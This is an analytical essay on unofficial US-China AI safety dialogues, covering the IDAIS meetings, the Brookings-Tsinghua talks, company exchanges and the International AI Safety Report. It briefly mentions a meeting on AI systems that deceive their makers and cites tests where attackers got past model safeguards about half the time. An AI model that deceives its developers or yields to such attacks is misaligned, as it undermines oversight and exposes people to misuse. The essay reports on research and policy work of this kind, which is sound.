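Like Pugwash, the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring scientists from rival countries together to agree on a danger and then tell governments about it. The Chinese members are public figures, whereas American physicists who worked with China's weapons scientists sometimes learned only decades later whom they had been dealing with. The best-known Chinese member, Andrew Yao, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xi Jinping has written to him.

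### Five meetings in two and a half years

Yao convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University. They met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, organised the meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. According to FAR.AI's press release, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

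The group met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines for AI development. In Venice that September, it discussed how countries should prepare for an AI emergency, and in Shanghai in July 2025, it discussed AI systems that deceive their makers. The fifth meeting was at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report from Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang founded. All four convenors attended, and the meeting's statement concerned criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

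After most of these meetings, the scientists took their statement to people in power. In Beijing they agreed on a text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the dialogues' website. In Shanghai the scientists again met senior officials and executives, and in Venice they met a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The website does not name the Chinese officials. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

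### Organisers and donors

The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Heide also co-wrote, with two others, the guide to AI safety dialogues that recommends inviting participants who already care about safety. Guest and colleagues had in mind meetings on catastrophic risk with people from American and Chinese institutions, which is a fair description of what the forum set up.

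The forum accepts no money from AI companies. Its known grants come from Western philanthropists:

- Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that treats advanced AI as one of its focus areas, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513, according to Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*.
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian technology investor, gave $500,000 in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, a list of grants.
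- The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

These grants total about $2.1 million. None of the donors has a tie to Beijing comparable to Cyrus Eaton's friendship with Khrushchev, which hurt Pugwash in the United States. But two of them also fund a good deal of other work on AI risk, so an American who thinks the risk is exaggerated could say that the scientists depend on funders who already believe in it. A Chinese critic could object that all the known money is Western, though two Chinese institutions, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were partners in the 2025 meeting and may have shared its costs.

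The hosts have also helped shape the dialogues' reputation. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, co-hosted the Venice meeting and publishes the magazine that Gardels edits, so his essay presenting the dialogues as a successor to Pugwash came from a host. That is a reason to check the comparison.

### The size and membership of the group

The dialogues' website lists 20 signatories to the Ditchley statement, 25 to the Beijing statement and 33 to the Venice statement. The meetings are therefore about the size of the first Pugwash conference, which had 22 scientists, and a little larger than the Doty group. They happen roughly twice a year, about as often as the early Pugwash conferences, whereas the Doty group sometimes went two years without a joint meeting.

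Continuity is weaker, since 27 of the 47 people who signed those three statements signed only one. Eleven signed all three. Apart from Heide, McGurk and Gleave, they are Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A core of eight could be enough, since the Doty group relied heavily on two people. How much the eight talk between meetings is not public.

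Chinese industry was better represented than American industry. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice. The only signatory from a leading American AI company was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, also in Venice. Because private companies build most frontier AI, the absence of the other American firms is a serious gap. Pugwash did not have this problem because governments owned the nuclear weapons.

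The list includes no serving American or Chinese official, so these are Track II meetings. However, Ong Chen Hui, a senior manager at Singapore's digital regulator, signed the Venice statement.

Unlike the Doty group, the AI scientists publish a consensus each time they meet, so officials who did not attend can at least read the result. But most of their meetings last two to four days, and a text that two dozen people must sign within a day or two is likely to contain mostly what they believed when they arrived. Turning a red line into a threshold and a test also takes time, as progress on missile defence did.

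### Who listens in Beijing

Yao and Xi exchanged letters in 2024, but neither letter mentioned AI safety, according to summaries by Xinhua, the state news agency. Yao taught at American universities before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, and he later gave up his American citizenship, according to Ling's *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship after return*. He wrote to Xi about his 20 years of training students and doing research in China. Xi's reply, made public on 12 June, three months after the Beijing dialogue, praised Yao's dedication and asked him to help China produce talent and become self-reliant in science and technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024).

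The exchange still shows that Xi knows who Yao is and wants the public to know he approves of him. Two months later, The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) named Yao as the most prominent of a small group of elite scientists whom the Communist Party listened to and who were resisting those who wanted faster development. Topchiev's reports to Khrushchev are better evidence of access, because they concerned the Pugwash conferences themselves.

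Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who studies how governments manage technology, has a more formal route to China's leaders. He signed the Beijing and Venice statements and attended the Shanghai meeting. He has also lectured three times at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. At these sessions an expert explains a subject to the leaders and suggests what they might do. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about the April 2025 session on AI, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, calls the sessions important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders.

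Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave that lecture, not Xue, according to the official summary translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Zheng did not sign any of the first three IDAIS statements. At its session on AI, the Politburo therefore heard from someone outside the dialogues' usual circle, and Xue's three lectures are better evidence of his general standing than of the dialogues' reach.

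Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting he attended. Two of the laboratory's researchers had already signed in Venice. He may matter more as someone whose views others in the field take seriously than as a messenger. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines his views alongside those of Huang Tiejun, who signed in Beijing, and another scientist, Zhang Bo. The essay argues that Xi does not set all Chinese AI policy, and that scientists' public arguments help frame the choices officials consider. This kind of influence is hard to trace because it does not happen in any single conversation.

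Zhang Ya-Qin's public record is mostly in business and research, and he has no known exchange with Xi like Yao's. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, probably understands better than any of the scientists how an idea moves through the Chinese government. The dialogues seem well connected in Beijing, though largely through Tsinghua University, where Yao, Zhang and Xue all work.

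### Who listens in Washington

The three best-known Western members have weaker ties to the American government. Bengio works in Montréal, and Geoffrey Hinton, who joined at the Beijing meeting, is an emeritus professor in Toronto. Russell teaches in California but is British. Early in 2026 Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

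The policymakers who appear in public with these scientists are mostly from elsewhere. In 2026 Bengio shared a panel with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Russell sat on another with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio confirming that the American government declined to sign the 2026 edition of his international report.

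Few if any serving American officials are known to take advice from any of the three. Hinton's Nobel Prize and public following do not necessarily give him access to the White House. At the United Nations' AI dialogue in the summer of 2026, Katie Strickland, the senior adviser sent by the White House, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, while most of the non-governmental groups consulted beforehand had ranked safety first.

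Wiesner attended the Moscow Pugwash conference in 1960 and joined Kennedy's staff within months, but no signatory of the AI statements is known to have made a similar move under President Trump. Some American members are well connected, such as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who signed the Venice statement. They are a route to a future administration, as Pugwash's American members were in the late 1950s.

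The American government became more worried about AI in 2026, but apparently for another reason. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to only a limited group that spring because of the security risks, and that by May the administration was considering a government review of new models before release. Officials reacted to the model within weeks, although they had not responded to three years of scientists' statements. This fits Haas's point about shocks, but leaders who suddenly want advice tend to turn first to people they already know, and they don't know the dialogues' Western members.

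### Suspicion in China

Some influential people in China think that talk of safety will make their country lose the AI race. Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who runs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, has compared AI in importance to the Mao-era project that gave China long-range nuclear weapons. Yin Hejun, the science minister, wrote in 2024 that development was China's greatest source of security. The Economist also reports that some economic officials feared overzealous regulation would make China less competitive.

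The United States is in the background of these arguments even when they do not mention it. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. To Beijing, a Western-funded group that wants to restrict the most advanced models can therefore look like another way for the United States to contain China.

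The London statement gives this suspicion some support. It calls for testing models that cross certain thresholds and delaying their release, especially if they are "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, while the leading American firms mostly sell access to models they keep. The same rule would therefore burden China more. But the statement also asks governments to restrict closed models, and it says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. American writers express the concern about open models more bluntly. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, call China's open models riskier than American ones.

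The scientists' best defense is their own record. It is difficult to portray Yao as an instrument of American policy when he gave up his American passport and told Xi that he wanted to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Chinese company leaders, who had the most to lose from a plan to hold China back, also signed the Beijing red lines. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that Beijing itself had made AI safety a higher priority, although the subject remained tied to competition with other countries.

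It is less clear how many Chinese experts agree with Yao. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes a public that sees AI mainly as useful and a government that promotes its applications. The skeptics among the Chinese elite described in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* worry largely about waste, inefficiency and jobs. An official in Beijing could respect Yao and still regard his fear of catastrophe as a minority opinion.

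### Suspicion in the United States

Americans who distrust the dialogues can make their case even if the Chinese scientists are sincere. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank that studies China, argue that the party is pursuing AGI in earnest and wants both rapid deployment and frontier breakthroughs, contrary to the common view that Beijing cares only about practical applications. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. If that is the policy, American scientists would be naive to predict China's actions from an agreement with Yao.

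The first part of this argument seems right, and Guest and colleagues similarly warned that participants may overestimate one another's influence. China's ambition makes agreement harder, but a government racing towards AGI also has reason to fear losing control of it, just as the Soviet Union could build missiles and still want a test ban.

Former American officials reply that safety talks are also useful to Washington even if China is a determined rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that such talks give valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were defending official talks, but scientists' meetings also offer insight into Chinese thinking. Pugwash's Western organisers wanted something similar from Soviet scientists who had insight into the Kremlin. The argument is a good one to use in Washington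 but risky to make in public, because it would seem to confirm the suspicions of any Chinese official who thinks the meetings serve American interests.

Critics also call the scientists alarmists, but the scientists have made a prediction that is easier to test than most. In London they estimated that, on current trends, people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Critics will be able to check this in the spring of 2027. If the estimate proves wrong, the next warning about biological weapons will be much easier to dismiss.

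### Tracing the statements into official texts

The organisers and their supporters say that governments have used the statements. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the press release from Venice, quotes a claim that many governments, including China's, have relied on them when writing policy and regulations. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says more cautiously that unofficial statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing informed later Track I negotiations. Neither source gives an example of a clause that a negotiator took from a statement.

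The most promising sign that the dialogues may have influenced policy comes from China. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed "early warning thresholds", test results that would signal a model was becoming dangerous, and recommended emergency preparedness agreements between countries. Five months later, at the AI summit in Paris, a new Chinese safety body circulated documents that included a plan to set early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. According to the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented" and proposed systems for monitoring the technology, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk notes that this was much more specific than earlier policy and close to the wording of the Paris documents, and connects it with the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue.

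The order of events is consistent with the Venice meeting having influenced Chinese policy, and two of the people likely to have passed on its ideas are known. But "early warning" and "emergency response" are also ordinary terms in Chinese disaster management, and officials could have applied them to AI without the meeting. Yao and Xue may equally have been making these points at home for years before bringing them to the dialogues, much as the American strategists Adler describes worked out arms control among themselves before the Soviet side heard it. Historians can trace the black boxes from six scientists to a letter between two leaders because the device was so unusual. General phrases are much harder to trace, and the dialogues' influence would be easier to follow if the scientists proposed something as specific as a number of seismic stations.

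The dialogues' clearest link to a government-backed text is to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts. The consensus's steering committee includes Bengio, Russell, Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin. Kwok-Yan Lam, the institute's executive director according to the dialogues' website, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Almost every step from the dialogues to the document can be traced to a named person, but the document is a list of research topics, and Singapore is not one of the two governments the scientists most need to persuade.

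## Policy and company talks between American and Chinese experts

The scientists at the international dialogues had to find officials who would read their statements, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security includes several former officials.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at its annual forum in July 2019. Brookings researchers then asked Fu Ying, who chaired the centre, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue, and they first met that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in a public discussion among participants, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

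Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. He feared that if both countries developed military AI without talking, each would misread the other's intentions and arm faster. He also thought nuclear norms had emerged first between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries, so he wanted to begin with the two leaders in AI.

Colin Kahl, the former under secretary of defense, heads the American team. Ryan Hass, by Edelman's account, had in effect run an earlier state visit by Xi to the United States, and Edelman spent years in a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese side, including two retired senior colonels from the National Defence University, and mentions "a few important team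 members who prefer not to be identified". The best-connected person may therefore not be on the list, so outsiders trying to judge the group's access to the Chinese leadership have the same difficulty that American physicists had with Yang Fujia.

The Berggruen Institute, which also co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Venice, and Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation paid for the dialogue. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026), or about two a year. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) records that nearly 40 members took part in the twelfth.

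### Memos, war games and a glossary

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail.

If American generals believe that the Chinese military doesn't know how often an image-recognition system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, they will expect China to deploy such systems early and without safeguards. They will then be tempted to skip some of their own testing to keep up. Chinese generals may think the same about the Americans. If the memos show that experts on both sides know about the problem, the generals have one less reason to rush. But the memos could only show what the experts knew, and the people running a weapons programme can ignore their country's experts.

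Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the dialogue. They began as short hypothetical cases and became games in which Chinese and Americans played on the same team. She wrote the cases so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which let players look for a way out of the crisis without defending their own government. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider says the differences between their proposals showed what each considered most dangerous.

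The glossary of AI terms took longest. Tsinghua's experts proposed 64 terms and Brookings' experts 42, and by February 2023 they had worked out joint interpretations of 25. As Hass and Kahl explained in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published instead of looking for a compromise wording. The first instalment came out in August 2024. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which had needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

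Edelman sees the two governments as sharing an interest in avoiding an unintended war and in keeping hackers and terrorists from using AI for attacks. Xiao says the work built trust among the participants, and Meserole gives much of the credit to dinners and side conversations held before the pandemic moved the meetings online. Xiao admits that political tension limited what they achieved and that new sanctions made it harder to meet.

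Edelman hopes that Track II makes up for its weaker access with better ideas. The best candidate for an example from the dialogue is the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Who can claim the nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Two months later Kahl said that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already agreed on the principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it.

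The dates support him. Hass and Kahl wrote in April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, that both teams shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Tsinghua interim report, published within a day of their article, lists the dialogue's achievements without mentioning nuclear weapons. The Tsinghua team may have thought the point too sensitive to announce, or less important than Brookings did.

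Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, takes part in a separate Track II dialogue on military AI. He told KPBS in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". His group had direct contact with the American government. Its members met Pentagon officials before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to report back afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. However, the briefings described in the article were about standards for testing weapons, not nuclear launch decisions.

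Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead credits the statement to the official talks that the two governments held in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called that meeting shambolic, which casts doubt on that explanation, but he belongs to a channel that claims some of the credit. Officials also had six months after Geneva to settle the wording. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and that human control was "a good place to start" because it was straightforward, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

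Sullivan's explanation weakens the experts' claim, because officials in either capital could have thought of such a straightforward idea without help. The experts may still have made it easier to accept in Beijing, since Chinese scholars and retired officers had been discussing it with Americans for years and it had done them no harm. That seems likely, but almost all the evidence comes from participants. No published memo shows the idea passing from either dialogue to an official, and no Chinese official is known to have said that it did.

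There is better evidence for another use of Track II, which is testing a government's own ideas. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, direct talks between the two militaries stopped. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that her side floated ideas in Track II meetings about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. Her side then took the ideas into formal channels, and the presidents agreed in November 2023 to restart the talks. Beran used the channel herself and has described each step. The ideas seem to have come from the White House rather than the dialogue, which provided a deniable way to try them out.

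The Lima statement also needs much more work before it is a ready proposal. Suppose an officer has six minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and an AI system reports with 97 per cent certainty that missiles are coming. If he gives the order, a human has controlled the decision, even though he had no other information. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, suggests dividing nuclear operations into separate steps and identifying the risk that AI poses at each. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and thinks Track II could start to define which other strategic weapons the principle of human control should cover.

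### Other unofficial dialogues

Shanahan's group has gone into more detail than most. The former senior American official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that the Chinese participants arrived wanting to agree on principles, and that the Americans used hypothetical cases to show why principles were not enough. In one case, an autonomous weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land". Green-Land blames the algorithm, but Blue-Land does not believe this. To be believed, Green-Land would need records of how it tested the weapon before the accident and a way of investigating afterwards that Blue-Land would accept. The group was therefore drafting standards for both.

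The talks were sometimes uncomfortable. A Chinese participant once proposed a "75% safety level", perhaps as a joke, and asked whether the remaining risk meant one dead American. The former official assumed that Chinese intelligence collected information at every meeting. He said he did not mind, because the Americans' points would reach Beijing faster in an intelligence report.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the nonprofit organisation that Beran is about to lead, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, ended with a written agreement, National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The participants pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so officials who agree to discuss AI safety may not have agreed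 on a subject. They wanted the two countries to:

- promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- work on methods for testing models that give comparable results in both countries;
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control, made up of leading AI laboratories and safety experts and shielded from the ups and downs of relations.

The first of these is specific enough for a negotiator to use, though the participants did not explain how either country would determine who was behind an attack. Publishing an agreement also has a drawback. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who attended several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people speak more frankly when they don't need to reach a public consensus.

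Some dialogues include serving officials. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with an American group that included the Asia Society, for the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. AI was one of several subjects. Tsinghua's centre also held four dialogues on AI with European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

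There are fewer separate routes into either government than there are dialogues, because the same people attend several of them. Xiao Qian took part in both the Brookings and National Committee dialogues. Fu Ying belongs to the Brookings dialogue and signed the scientists' statements. Participants can therefore carry an idea quickly from one meeting to another, but several channels would weaken together if either Xiao or Fu lost her standing in Beijing.

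### Whom the participants can reach

In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay published by China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that these dialogues rarely affect American policy. Li writes that the researchers who attend them and the people who brief congressional committees on AI work in "largely separate professional worlds". Private foundations worried about AI safety fund the researchers, while the people who brief Congress work in think tanks that depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, and focus on keeping America's lead. Li gives the example of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, which has no channel into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that develops American technical standards.

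The criticism seems exaggerated for people like Kahl and Shanahan, who ran large parts of the Pentagon. Party affiliation may matter more than profession, since Kahl and Beran both served under Biden, and some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration takes less interest in the dialogues than its predecessors did. An American delegation with nobody the current administration trusts will have little access until the next administration, however well its members know Washington. Li's proposal that both governments recruit officials from Track II could help if the American recruits came from both parties.

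The equivalent problem in China is about where power lies in the bureaucracy. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, drew up a guide to the Chinese bodies that deal with AI after the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks. He warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalries among them and that parts of his guide are informed speculation. It includes these bodies:

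- The Cyberspace Administration writes most of China's binding rules on AI and runs compulsory tests of models. It answers to a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries. It has close ties to He Lifeng, the vice premier who negotiates with Washington on trade.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on where the science is heading.
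- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles AI diplomacy through its arms control department.

Sheehan finds that the Chinese people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, and that those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. The Cyberspace Administration is in the second group. It has mostly worked on keeping AI from producing politically unwelcome content, and it began to address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control only in the past two years or so.

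This affects what the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue can achieve. Fu Ying's career in the foreign ministry suits a diplomatic statement about nuclear weapons, but a proposal for testing frontier models before release would have to reach the Cyberspace Administration and the bodies under it that draft technical standards. None of the 17 named members of the Tsinghua team is listed as working for any of these bodies, though the unnamed members might.

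### Why companies have to take part

Edelman points out that no state has the monopoly on AI that governments had on nuclear weapons. An American president who agreed with Xi to delay dangerous models would have to get OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to comply, by law or by persuasion. The companies also know things that former officials don't, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests or how well their safeguards contained it, and they can change their own testing without waiting for a treaty. Yet Edelman notes that companies are generally not invited to United Nations processes labeled "intergovernmental."

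The best-known attempt to include companies took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions, and governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relies on a *Financial Times* report. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, according to IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024). DailyAI reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part.

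The American companies in Geneva were talking mostly to Chinese academics. The International Dialogues on AI Safety include Chinese executives but almost nobody from the American laboratories. The National Committee's delegation in Beijing included investors, an insurance executive and a technology trade association, but nobody employed by an American company that builds frontier models. The delegation's agreement recommended including AI companies.

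In September 2024 the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for language models through the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva, GZERO Media reported in *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. The standards concern problems such as data leaks and model tampering, which every company wants to prevent and can discuss without revealing much about how to build a better model. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a paper from Oxford, recommends that industry groups either admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them, particularly on ways to show where content came from.

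Chinese companies have also made safety commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists among the main topics of early 2025. American officials can ask about these commitments, but they can't tell whether a company is keeping them without a test whose results both countries accept. The National Committee's proposal for comparable testing methods would therefore be useful even if the two governments never agreed on common rules.

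Company leaders cannot always say what their governments will do. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories said at the 2026 Shanghai AI conference that officials were not pressing them to stop releasing open models, while press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. The executives may have been keeping quiet about such a plan, or they may not have known of it. Either way, a foreign participant who relied on their word could be misled.

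The leading American executives hardly need Track II to reach Western politicians. Brookings reports that heads of government had a working lunch with technology leaders at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, and that France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The executives struggle more for credibility in Beijing. In September 2026 American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI, which KPBS reports "did not go over well in China". A slowdown would preserve whatever lead those companies had, just as a missile limit signed in 1967 would have preserved the American lead in missiles.

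That lead may be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released a new model in September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Benchmarks are a rough guide to who is ahead, and Beijing may care more about its shortage of advanced chips. But if the gap is closing, Chinese companies will have less reason to see a limit as a way of keeping them behind.

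## The International AI Safety Report in Washington and Beijing

The policy dialogues leave few written records that outsiders can check, but the International AI Safety Report is public. In it, scientists summarise research on frontier AI and its risks for any government that wants to use it. Washington and Beijing each nominated an adviser for the first full edition, in January 2025, but the American adviser was no longer involved by the second, in February 2026.

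### How the scientists write it

The Safety Report began at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who also convenes the scientists' dialogues, to chair it, according to the UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers, most of them at universities and research institutes. They summarise existing studies and do not run experiments. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating government nominates one member of the panel, as do the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition that they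 adopt reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, run the secretariat.

The panel gives "technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the Safety Report endorses any policy. Under the procedures, the writers should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts disagree. If a disagreement persists, they can note the dissenting view. A nominee can therefore criticise a paragraph, but the nominee's government cannot strike it out, and a government that strongly dislikes the result can do little except withdraw its name.

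Some nominees are serving officials, so the panel resembles a Track 1.5 meeting more than a Track II one. The first American nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce, while China chose an academic, Zeng Yi. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of the panel's members in July 2025, members will promote the findings in their own countries. Each participating country therefore has a named person who is supposed to do this, an arrangement the scientists' dialogues lack.

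### What the editions found

An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. It described disagreement among experts about basic questions. Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

The January 2025 edition had 96 contributors and divided the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes using AI for scams, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary errors and the loss of human control over an AI system. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of AI through society.

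Writing on the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently. He had to add a note at the front telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written.

The team responded by publishing shorter updates between editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. They also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models as a precaution against misuse of the models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

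The second update, in November, covered safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cited tests in which skilled attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7 per cent, and about 97 per cent of attackers would get through with 50 attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these numbers are only a guide. But a red line is hard to turn into a rule because the rule would have to specify the number of attempts that safeguards must withstand. Otherwise, two honest laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

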